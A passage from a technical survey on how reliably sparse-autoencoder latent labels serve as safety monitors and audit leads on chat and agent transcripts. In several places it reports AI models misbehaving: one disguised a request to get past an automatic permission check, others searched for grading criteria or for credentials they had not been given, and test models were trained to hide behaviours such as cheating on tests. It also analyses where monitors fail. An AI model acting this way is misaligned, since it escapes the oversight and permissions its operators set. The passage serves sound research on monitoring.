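Very little has been published on tool-using agents, and no study appears to score existing labels on coding-agent transcripts. Researchers studying other kinds of agent have tended to train new dictionaries. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained one on 500 recorded runs of a robot-control model, and *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained one on a game-playing agent's decisions. Neither paper tested whether existing labels carried over to its agent.

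The closest thing to a field test is in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026). In one episode, an automatic check stopped an earlier version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. Anthropic reports that in such episodes, latents associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. It took this as a sign that the model was aware of being deceptive, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Those ambiguous cases are the most interesting because the labels would add information that the transcript lacks.

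Anthropic's method of finding other episodes makes it hard to judge how often the labels are right. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, describes a system that flagged training transcripts in which chosen latents reached the 99th percentile of their activity, then grouped the transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour. This selects episodes in which a label already seemed to match the behaviour, so we can't tell from them how often the same latents were just as active during harmless work, or inactive during bad behaviour.

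One published example also shows how hard it is to tell whether a latent responds to the topic of wrongdoing or to the act. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, describes a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that fired on words such as "dishonest" while the model was proposing to empty some files instead of deleting them. The label fits, but a search for the word "dishonest" would have found the same passage.

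## How reliable is a safety monitor built on labelled latents?

Investigators can use labelled latents to choose where to look, but the latents alone are a poor basis for deciding that a conversation is harmful. How much damage a wrong label does depends on which of these two uses a team makes of them.

### What each use asks of the label

The simplest monitor is an alarm on one latent. Someone searches the labels, finds "requests for dangerous or illegal acts", sets a threshold for that latent's activation, and sends every conversation that exceeds it to a reviewer. They choose the latent by its label, and the label is also the only description of what an alert means. If the label is accurate on web pages but not on chat, nothing else in the system will correct it.

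A classifier combines several latents, using weights learned from marked examples. Its predictions don't depend on the latents' labels, as with the linear probes in the previous section. Labels matter only if the team uses them to discard latents that look irrelevant, or if a reviewer reads them to find out why the classifier flagged a conversation, in which case a bad label can mislead the reviewer.

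An investigator can also use the labels of active latents as leads to check by reading the transcript or questioning the model. For this purpose, labels only have to be right often enough to make checking them worthwhile. But finding no active latents with deception labels is very weak evidence that a model is not being deceptive. In the tests by DeLeeuw and colleagues, most latents labelled as being about deception did not activate on most of the deceptive examples.

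### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles a million chats, of which 100 are harmful. An alarm catches 80 per cent of the harmful chats and goes off on 0.1 per cent of the others. If $p$ is the share of chats that are harmful, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)} = \frac{80}{80 + 1{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

Now suppose the team moves the alarm to a million agent transcripts, again with 100 harmful ones, and the label fits less well there.

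| Setting | Right alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Agent text, false-alarm rate triples | 80 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| Agent text, catch rate also halves | 40 | 3,000 | 1.3% |

Reviewers who used to read about 14 conversations to find a harmful one would now have to read 76. If the monitor caught harmful conversations at the original rate, its false-alarm rate would have to be 0.008 per cent for half its alarms to be correct.

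These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't judge whether an alarm will work from the label scores in earlier sections. A scorer that tests a label on a few dozen snippets where the latent doesn't fire can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.3 per cent. Even 1,000 harmless agent transcripts would produce only about one false alarm at the lower rate and three at the higher.

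### Google DeepMind's test

The best-known comparison of latents with a simpler monitor is a 2025 study by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike any in the training data. They expected dictionaries to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a monitor based on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn quirks of the training set.

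The training and validation sets combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests included added jailbreaks. Some requests were turned into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the text, so a prompt could contain many alarming words without asking for anything harmful. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. A further 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the training data lacked.

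A linear probe on the raw activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit even the training set. About 20 latents together fitted the training set and did well on the validation set, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the latents to do better than the probe on those prompts.

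For the single-latent result, the researchers picked the latent that best separated thousands of marked examples. Someone who picks a latent for an alarm by reading labels, without any examples, can at best match its performance on the training set.

The original dictionaries were trained on pretraining documents in chat format and had never processed the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the ordinary linear probe. The dictionaries also lose some of the relevant information before anyone selects a latent. A linear probe trained on the original dictionary's full reconstruction scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on the validation set, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar prompts. After fine-tuning, the shortfall on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

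Even the linear probe's score doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. An AUROC of 0.999 means that the harmless prompt outscores the harmful one in one of every 1,000 pairs. At a threshold that catches 80 per cent of harmful prompts, the false-alarm rate could be from zero to 0.5 per cent. Each false alarm outscores the fifth of harmful prompts that the monitor misses, so the rate can't exceed 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. At that upper limit, the service in the example would have 5,000 false alarms per million chats.

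### Why did the latents do worse?

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of latents for it. That would be a basic problem for the method, since safety teams want to detect concepts like harmful intent. The concept could also be fuzzy and depend on the values of whoever marked the examples, but then it is surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

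Alternatively, the model may use a few clear concepts that the dictionary learned badly or missed. A small classifier would then have to approximate the missing directions with the latents available. Training the dictionary better might fix this.

The last possibility is that the dictionary represents accidental patterns in the data as well as it represents real signs of harm. A classifier limited to a few latents would then not necessarily favour the real signs. Discarding suspicious latents might help, but the researchers had in effect already done this when they used latents to find such patterns and remove them from the data.

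The gain from chat data and the information missing from the reconstructions both favour the second explanation. They also fit Kissane and colleagues' finding that a dictionary trained on the Pile lacked a clear latent for refusal. But half the gap remained after fine-tuning, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of that half each explanation accounts for.

### Good labels that don't travel

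In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. They also tested training sets that were small, unbalanced or contained some wrong answers. When the classifiers used only the last token, those built on latents beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. In a follow-up on 60 of the datasets, classifiers that pooled latents over the whole text beat the baseline on 19.6 per cent, but on only 8.7 per cent once the baseline could use the whole text too.

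One of their latents, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire at all on the French for "living room". A reader couldn't have predicted this from the label. An alarm for a dangerous subject could likewise miss most of what it normally catches when users switch languages.

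Another latent picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search of the labels for Italy would miss this latent, though a classifier could still use it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether labels could improve a classifier. For three tasks on which latents had generalised badly, they took the eight most informative latents and had a language model rank them by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the change of data had lowered it. The labels helped to identify some irrelevant latents, but the relevant ones, such as the living-room latent, often generalised badly too.

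### How much can false alarms vary?

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the most useful evidence on how a change of text affects false alarms. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary prompts. He then trained classifiers on 17 of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one.

A linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's raw activations had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. On datasets left out of training, its AUROC fell to 0.912, compared with 0.838 for a classifier on latents. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the classifier on latents did better, classifying 76.2 per cent of the held-out prompts correctly, compared with 68.3 per cent for the one on raw activations.

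The false-alarm rate of the Llama latent classifier depended heavily on the kind of harmless text. It was 0.2 per cent on the Dolly instruction dataset, 4.4 per cent on a set that includes technical support questions and 14.3 per cent on emails from Enron. The highest rate is about 70 times the lowest, compared with three times in the invented example. These rates would be unusable in a real service, which would set a much stricter threshold than the default one Fomin used on a collection in which nearly half the prompts were malicious.

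The classifier's catch rate on entirely malicious datasets ranged from 36 per cent to 100 per cent, with the highest rate on InjecAgent, a set of tool-call transcripts with hidden instructions. The InjecAgent result is weak evidence of reliability on agent text, because none of the five entirely harmless datasets consists of tool calls, and a classifier that flagged every tool call would have scored just as well. With raw activations, the catch rate on InjecAgent was 98.9 per cent for Llama and zero for a small Qwen model.

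To find out which latents the classifier could rely on, Fomin compared each latent's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

An $r_j$ near 1 means that no single dataset was responsible for the latent's weight. If the weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out, $r_j$ is 0.1, and the latent was probably helping to recognise that dataset rather than attacks in general. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28 per cent on Llama and 44 per cent on Gemma had an $r_j$ below 0.5. That cutoff is a matter of judgement, and other reasonable choices give between 14 and 56 per cent on Llama.

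This causes trouble for a reviewer who reads labels to understand an alert. The obvious way to explain a classifier's decision is to list the latents with the largest contributions, where a latent's contribution is its strength times its weight. Fomin also multiplied each contribution by $r_j$ to lower the rank of latents that depend on one dataset, which changed the top 20 for 98 per cent of the 1,000 prompts he checked. A latent near the top of an ordinary list can have an accurate label and still rank there because, say, the harmless training prompts contained a lot of emails. Removing the 14 suspect latents on Llama barely changed the classifier's AUROC, since other latents compensated for their removal. Nobody has tested whether the adjusted lists help human reviewers.

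### A question mark worth noticing

Labels are more useful when someone can check what they suggest. Smith and colleagues, in an early version of their experiment, looked at the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by treating any question as harmless.

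The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Removing them also improved the linear probe, so the latents contributed to the probe's result even though it outperformed them. The researchers doubt they would have noticed the flaw using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

The label "Question marks" didn't have to be precise, because the researchers could check the explanation it suggested within minutes by looking at the prompts. If the explanation had been wrong, they would have lost only those minutes.

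An ordinary classifier can also provide such leads. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They reached the same conclusion without a dictionary by running an ordinary classifier over text from the Pile and reading the passages it scored highest. Dictionaries still have practical advantages, because sites such as Neuronpedia already have the labels and latents can separate patterns that a single probe mixes together.

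The average quality of a dictionary's labels can also mislead an investigator. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual average counts every latent equally, while an investigator mostly sees latents that fire often. Suppose that 99 per cent of latents have good labels, but the other 1 per cent have poor labels and account for half of all firings. The average score would be high, yet half the labels the investigator reads would be poor. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each label's score by how often its latent fires. For a monitor, those firing rates should come from the conversations or transcripts it will process.

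### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured whether labelled latents help an investigator uncover hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests. They produced 56 models in total by varying the training method and how they taught the models not to confess.

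The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in some runs, use one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool.

The latent tool ran each target on 50 general prompts and recorded the 50 strongest latents at every token, using Goodfire's dictionary and labels. Claude then removed labels about syntax and other low-level matters, and token positions where the active labels had no common theme. The investigator received the remaining labels.

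With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The latent tool helped little on any type of target. The best tool generated many varied openings and had the target continue them as plain text, without using the target's internals. It raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

The labels clearly helped in one case. Some target models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With one of these models, the investigator discovered this in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it, because labels about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes, and the paper presents this case as an illustration, selected from many combinations of tools and models.

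An investigator can miss a hidden behaviour even when a latent's label is relevant to it. In one case, a model cheated on programming tests, and its active latents included one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for cheating, and so missed it. The label indicated that the behaviour involved programming, but not that the model was cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as part of a wider gap between a tool turning up relevant evidence and an investigator using it successfully.

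*AuditBench* doesn't isolate label accuracy. Goodfire's labels came from chat rather than web text, and the dictionary came from the model before its hidden behaviour was trained in. The 50 general prompts may also have failed to trigger behaviours that need a particular context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the same labels. But in the same experiment, the investigator did worse with some other tools than with chat alone, because they gave it false leads.

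### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe labelled latents in use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) was the first to include evaluation tools from this kind of research. The Claude Opus 4.6 card (February 2026) lists sparse autoencoder latents among several experimental tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

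The Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026 describes the monitoring system from the previous section, which flagged transcripts when a latent reached the 99th percentile of its activity. Anthropic took more precautions than a simple alarm would involve. It trained the dictionary on a version of the model from after pretraining. It selected most of the latents using contrastive pairs, which are matched texts that differ in whether a concept such as deception is present, so the choice didn't depend on a label alone. After grouping the flagged transcripts, Claude discarded groups in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

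This procedure assumes that most alerts will be uninteresting. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts for each latent. With 50 latents firing independently, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one of them ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$). The later steps mostly determine which alerts matter, but Anthropic gives no figures for how many transcripts each step removed.

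Some latents fired on behaviour that reviewers would want to know about. One labelled "strategic manipulation" fired as the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its task. Latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired as the model found an indirect way to run commands that its tools didn't offer. Both actions appear in the transcripts, whether or not "manipulation" is the right word for what the first latent represents.

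The model's motives are harder to infer from labels. When the model tried to get around the automatic check described in the previous section, a second tool, which describes activations in sentences, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents for secrecy and policy violation tracked the circumvention of the check, but not a belief that this was wrong. Someone who saw only the labels could easily have inferred that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

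In one steering experiment, the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Turning up a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model more often stopped and refused. Turning the latent down also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky action and a sense that it is bad. So even when a latent's label fits the situation, its activation isn't a simple measure of how likely the model is to misbehave. The effects of individual latents also often changed during post-training, which is a reason to repeat such checks on each new version.

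Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described the usual workflow. Researchers find a worrying transcript, identify the important latents in it, and can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts. But even one transcript has far too many labels to read. A 500-token turn with 50 active latents per token produces 25,000 activations, many of them about syntax or wording.

As one remedy, Anthropic tested averaging the activations over a whole turn and training a dictionary on the averages, which leaves 50 latents to read in this example. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the strongest ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaged latents as the more complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They were less useful for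 identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for ordinary latents, because they lose specific words and phrases.

More recent cards give fixed labels a smaller role. For the white-box section of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an investigator with a natural language autoencoder, a model that writes a new description of each activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such tools are being developed partly because the outputs of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". Anthropic used latents for flagging in April, but in September the investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, looking for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations contained.

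A description written for each activation can't go out of date like a fixed label, but it can be wrong in other ways. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warned that an earlier tool of this kind could invent details, and gave more weight to ideas that recurred at several tokens. People also reviewed the groups of findings in September.

### Leads or alarms?

Labels can be useful as leads because the investigator can check them against other evidence. A label that is wrong four times out of five may still be worth following if random latents almost never turn up anything, as in Vetter and colleagues' search for misalignment latents. *AuditBench* suggests that this benefit depends on the investigator and the other tools available.

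The case for using a labelled latent as an alarm is weaker, because an alarm needs a low and stable false-alarm rate on the text it will monitor, and a label made from web snippets provides no estimate of that rate. Evidence from DeepMind and from Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that a linear probe is usually the better choice if a team has marked examples of what it wants to catch. Latents are most attractive when such examples don't exist, for instance when a team is looking for a motive it has never observed, but then the team also can't measure what share of cases the latent catches.

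A latent can still be useful as a first filter even if most of its alerts are false. In the service with a million chats, suppose that a latent catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged chats are harmful. If a second model reads all the flagged chats and keeps 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the others, 72 harmful chats and about 100 harmless ones remain, so 42 per cent of the final alerts are correct. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the latent. The second model also can't recover the 20 harmful chats that the latent missed, and the latent will miss more if its label fits agent text less well.

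Alarms that flag a whole model avoid part of the problem with rare events. OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent provided an early warning of this kind. The researchers were judging a few models rather than a million conversations, so they could investigate every rise in the latent's activity. The label's wording also mattered less, because they had already tested what the latent did in the chat model.

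## What does retraining or relabelling on chat text repair?

A team whose labels fit its conversations badly can train a new dictionary on chat text, fine-tune the one it has, add text from the domain it cares about to the training data, or keep the dictionary and rewrite the labels.

| Remedy | Effect on the latents | Effect on the labels | Can it supply a missing concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dictionary trained on chat text | All are new | All need writing from scratch | Yes, if the concept is common enough in the chat text |
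| Fine-tuning on chat text | They shift by different amounts | Old labels need rechecking | Sometimes |
| Extra text from one domain | Retraining replaces them, but a small add-on dictionary leaves them alone | New latents need labels | Yes, within that domain |
| Relabelling from deployment text | None | New labels replace the old ones | No |

Relabelling takes the least work, and it is enough when a latent is useful and only its description is wrong. It wouldn't have helped with refusal in the dictionary Kissane and colleagues trained on the Pile, because that dictionary spread the concept over dozens of latents.

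### DeepMind's comparison

Smith and colleagues' original dictionaries did badly at detecting harmful intent. They then compared several ways of retraining on chat data, including training new dictionaries from scratch and fine-tuning existing ones.

They also varied the fine-tuning. Some runs started from the base model's dictionary and others from the chat model's. Some started from an earlier checkpoint of the dictionary, so that total training stayed the same. In others, they first reset a share of the latents to random values, on the theory that latents already representing other concepts couldn't easily adapt to new chat concepts.

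Training from scratch and fine-tuning both improved on the original dictionaries in the probing task, and no variant was systematically better than the rest, as long as the training data included replies in some form. Adding the probes' own harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference either. This is a little surprising because, by the frequency argument, more harmful requests should produce better latents for them. The chat data may already have contained enough harmful requests, or the test may have been too noisy to detect a gain, as the team thinks is possible.

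The variants did differ in how well a language model could describe their latents, which the team measured with simulation scores that gave more weight to latents that fire often. Fine-tuning from the base model's dictionary scored slightly better than fine-tuning from the older chat dictionary, as long as no latents were reset. When latents were reset, scores could fall below those of the original chat dictionaries. Smith and colleagues suggest that the reset latents had too little training, because the fine-tuning was short compared with the original training. The latents that were replaced had also raised the average score, whether or not they helped to detect harm.

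They warn that these scores depend heavily on the dataset. The scoring method also generates a new label for each latent, so the comparison measures how easy the latents are to describe, not whether their old labels still fit. They recommend taking a dictionary trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on a little chat data, which is easier than training from scratch and did about as well.

### Two recipes from Google

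The chat dictionaries in the first *Gemma Scope* release cover three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues made the training text by putting the marker that opens the user's turn before each pretraining document and the marker that opens the model's turn after it. They trained on every position except the opening user marker, where activations are much larger. The training text therefore included many examples of the start of the model's turn, but they all came after web documents and had no reply following them. *Gemma Scope* suggested fine-tuning on chat as a later improvement.

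Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, adopted that suggestion. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and fine-tuned the base dictionaries on the results. This adds real requests and the model's own style of reply to the training text.

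Both sources of prompts are collections of conversations with chat assistants, not agent transcripts, so the fine-tuning data probably has few tool calls, file listings or long sequences of actions. By the frequency argument, we shouldn't expect this fine-tuning to produce a latent for, say, an agent that is about to exceed its permissions. The technical paper also doesn't measure how chat fine-tuning affected the labels. Its evaluations use pretraining text unless otherwise noted, and its breakdown of label scores by firing rate comes from the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

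A dictionary made for a chat model hasn't necessarily been trained on chat text. In *Qwen-Scope*, the dictionaries for the only instruction-tuned model were trained on Qwen's in-house pretraining data, as were those for the base models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released dictionaries for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but trained and evaluated them on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Dictionaries trained this way adapt to the chat model's weights, as the 5-million-token repair for Mistral did, but not to conversations. They can still be useful. He and colleagues found latents that pushed the models towards refusal, although they chose those latents by running a harmful request and a refusal through the model, not by reading labels.

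### Training only on conversations

Goodfire used LMSYS-Chat-1M for its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary after trying several combinations of datasets on the earlier Llama 3 8B. It reports that LMSYS gave the most effective latents for chat applications, but its summary includes no figures.

Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the latents for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 per cent of those for the 70B model because they were harmful or never fired. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which Goodfire attributes to the LMSYS conversations. Removing them makes sense for a product that lets customers steer a model, but a safety team may want those latents. If a search of such a dictionary's labels for violent crime finds little, it is worth checking first whether the publisher removed the relevant latents.

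It also matters whether conversations are kept whole during training. Developers usually join documents together and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so a block can contain the end of one conversation and the start of an unrelated one. The model's activations in the second conversation then partly reflect the first. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries trained on blocks of Pile text, blocks of chat text and whole dialogues, using 41 million tokens for each. For Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1 per cent of the latents from whole dialogues counted as high quality, compared with 7.0 per cent from Pile blocks and 10.2 per cent from chat blocks. Keeping dialogues whole therefore made a bigger difference than switching the blocks from Pile text to chat.

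The training runs used about a tenth as many tokens as Kissane and colleagues did, and the gap might narrow with more. Still, the result suggests keeping an agent's instructions in the same block as the actions they govern. If a developer cuts a transcript into blocks, an action can end up in a different block from the instruction that forbade it, and the instruction will then have no effect on the activations at the action. Even Li and colleagues cut off sequences at 8,192 tokens, which would shorten many agents' transcripts.

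### Adding text from one domain

General chat text may still contain too little about the subject a team wants to monitor. Anthropic had this problem in 2024 with a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, few of which were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the most important latent for predicting harmful prompts was about modifying pathogens. Anthropic described this result as preliminary and did not report label scores.

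*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains dictionaries for Gemma 2 on medical text alone. It reports that the latents in these dictionaries are more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope. Such a dictionary might work well for monitoring a hospital's assistant, but a general assistant would need many of them.

Changing the loss can have a similar effect to changing the text. Muhamed and colleagues trained some of their physics dictionaries with a "tilted" loss, which gives extra weight to whatever the dictionary reconstructs badly:

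$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_i}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero, $L_t$ is close to the plain average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss. At the team's setting of $t = 500$, one example with a loss of 0.05 contributes about five million times as much to the sum as 99 examples with losses of 0.01 combined. The dictionary can therefore learn latents for rare concepts. On physics papers, the tilted dictionary's labels were easier to understand than those of a dictionary trained on the same domain with the ordinary loss, but this comparison covers at most ten latents from each.

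A team that wants to keep its old labels can leave the existing dictionary alone and train a small second one on what the first fails to reconstruct. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* takes this approach. If $\hat{x}_{old}$ is the existing reconstruction, the add-on dictionary learns an output $\hat{x}_{new}$ that makes this error small on text from the new domain:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}_{old} - \hat{x}_{new} \rVert^2$$

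The toy dictionary from the first section returned (0, 0) for the activation (4, −3), so the add-on has to reconstruct the whole activation. A new latent with direction (0.8, −0.6) would fire on it at strength 5 and reconstruct it exactly. The new latent would not fire on the familiar activation (3, 4). The three old latents would behave as before in both cases.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) tested 1,024 add-on latents on chemistry text, and their labels scored higher than those of 1,024 randomly chosen old latents tested on general web text. Because the two sets were tested on different text, the result shows that the new latents are reasonably easy to describe, but not that their labels do better than the old ones on the same chemistry passages.

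### When a latent no longer deserves its label

Fine-tuning keeps each latent's number, so software that looks up labels by number will keep attaching the old labels. If the team reset some latents before fine-tuning, the old labels for those latents are almost certainly wrong. It is harder to tell whether the other latents' labels still hold.

The toy dictionary's third latent has an encoder direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −0.2. Suppose that fine-tuning on text with many activations like (4, −3) changes the encoder direction to (0.8, 0.6). The old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the latent's strength on the activation (3, 4) barely changes, from 4.8 to 4.6. Someone who rechecked the label on the original web text would find nothing wrong. But the latent now fires at 1.2 on (4, −3), where it did not fire before. If that activation means something different from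 (3, 4), the old label is wrong there.

In practice, a short round of fine-tuning may move latents much less than this. A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B compared three ways of extending a web-trained dictionary's coverage to school and college textbooks, using between 1 and 10 million tokens per subject. Fine-tuning improved reconstruction, but the encoders hardly changed, and the texts that most strongly activated each latent stayed almost the same. The old labels would have remained about as accurate, but the dictionary had gained no recognisably new concepts. A small add-on dictionary reconstructed slightly worse, but its latents fired less often on web text and were less similar to the old ones. The add-on's latents were also rated as more specific to maths in a blind comparison of 100 of its maths latents with 100 from a small dictionary trained directly on the textbooks.

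Fine-tuning that moves the latents less seems to keep the old labels more reliable, but it can also do less to capture missing concepts. Smith and colleagues' fine-tuning must have moved some latents usefully, because the best single latent for harmful intent became much better. When a latent improves in this way, its old label may no longer fit. Even if the encoder doesn't change, its latents can fire on different inputs if the chat model's activations have changed, as in feature drift.

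### Did anyone rewrite the published labels?

Neuronpedia lists the text behind each latent's examples. In the first Gemma Scope release, the examples for one latent in Gemma 2 9B's chat version come from the Pile, a pretraining dataset, in 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. Neuronpedia gives this latent three labels: "questions and expressions of uncertainty or doubt", "questions or requests", and a longer one about words that open a sentence. The differences matter to a monitor, because a user can make a request without expressing doubt. In autumn 2025, Neuronpedia rewrote many Gemma Scope labels with a newer method, including those for this chat model, but new wording based on the same Pile examples wouldn't repair a mismatch with chat.

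Gemma Scope 2 is better in this respect. Neuronpedia uses the Pile for a dictionary of the base Gemma 3 27B model, but for a dictionary of the chat version it uses 238,145 prompts from LMSYS and OpenAssistant, each 512 tokens long. One latent in the chat dictionary has its own machine-written label, "levels of impact, difficulty, value", with no score. Another has no label, so the site evidently didn't copy every label from the base model. These individual pages don't establish how Neuronpedia treated every latent.

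Chat examples don't guarantee a good label either. Neuronpedia labels one latent in Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", although its examples come from LMSYS chats. The sample was only 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens, or 1.28 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about 13 times, which is very little to base a description on. (Goodfire offers its own labels through its software.) For a few models, including gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia shows the strongest chat and non-chat examples side by side. This is more useful than either set alone because a reader can see whether one label fits both.

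### How to check labels before relying on them

Most parts of the following procedure have some published support, but no study appears to have carried out all of it.

1. Sample text from the deployment. Keep conversations and transcripts whole, with their control tokens, and set some aside for scoring. The Pile and LMSYS comparison and *Breaking the Block* both support using the right text and keeping it intact. Dividing the sample by conversation, so that no conversation supplies both labelling and test snippets, is a standard precaution. The sample has to be large: for a latent that fires on one token in 100,000, collecting 40 examples takes about 4 million tokens, and the test set needs more.

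2. Measure how often each latent fires in each format and role, including user messages, replies, tool calls, tool outputs and control tokens, and compare this with web text. Minder and colleagues' finding that many chat-specific latents fire mainly on template tokens supports counting those tokens separately. Using the rates to decide which labels to check first is an inference. If a latent fires on 0.02 per cent of tokens in web text and user messages but on 0.9 per cent in tool outputs, the tool outputs are the place to look. A stable rate doesn't clear a label, because the latent could fire equally often on different things.

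3. Write a new label without showing the labelling model the old one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relabels latents from ten documents on which a latent fires and ten on which it doesn't, and asks for the most specific property found only in the first ten. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses the five strongest examples and five random ones, because the strongest are often so alike that the label describes their surface wording. Hiding the old label is an inference. A labelling model that reads it may simply rephrase it, and agreement between the two labels would then mean little.

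4. Score the old and new labels on the same held-out snippets, from both deployment and web text. Scoring labels is routine, but this comparison appears to be unpublished for web labels on chat. With 50 firing and 50 silent snippets, a balanced accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.05 between two labels could easily be noise. The silent snippets should include some that fit the label. *DECODE* (2026) describes a fault called absorption, in which a latent seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another latent fires instead, and points out that scoring latents one at a time fails to reveal it.

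The four scores together help to choose a remedy, as these invented examples show:

| Old label, web | Old label, chat | New label, web | New label, chat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | The old label still holds |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.85 | The old label was too narrow, and the new one covers both |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 | The latent fires on different things in web text and chat |
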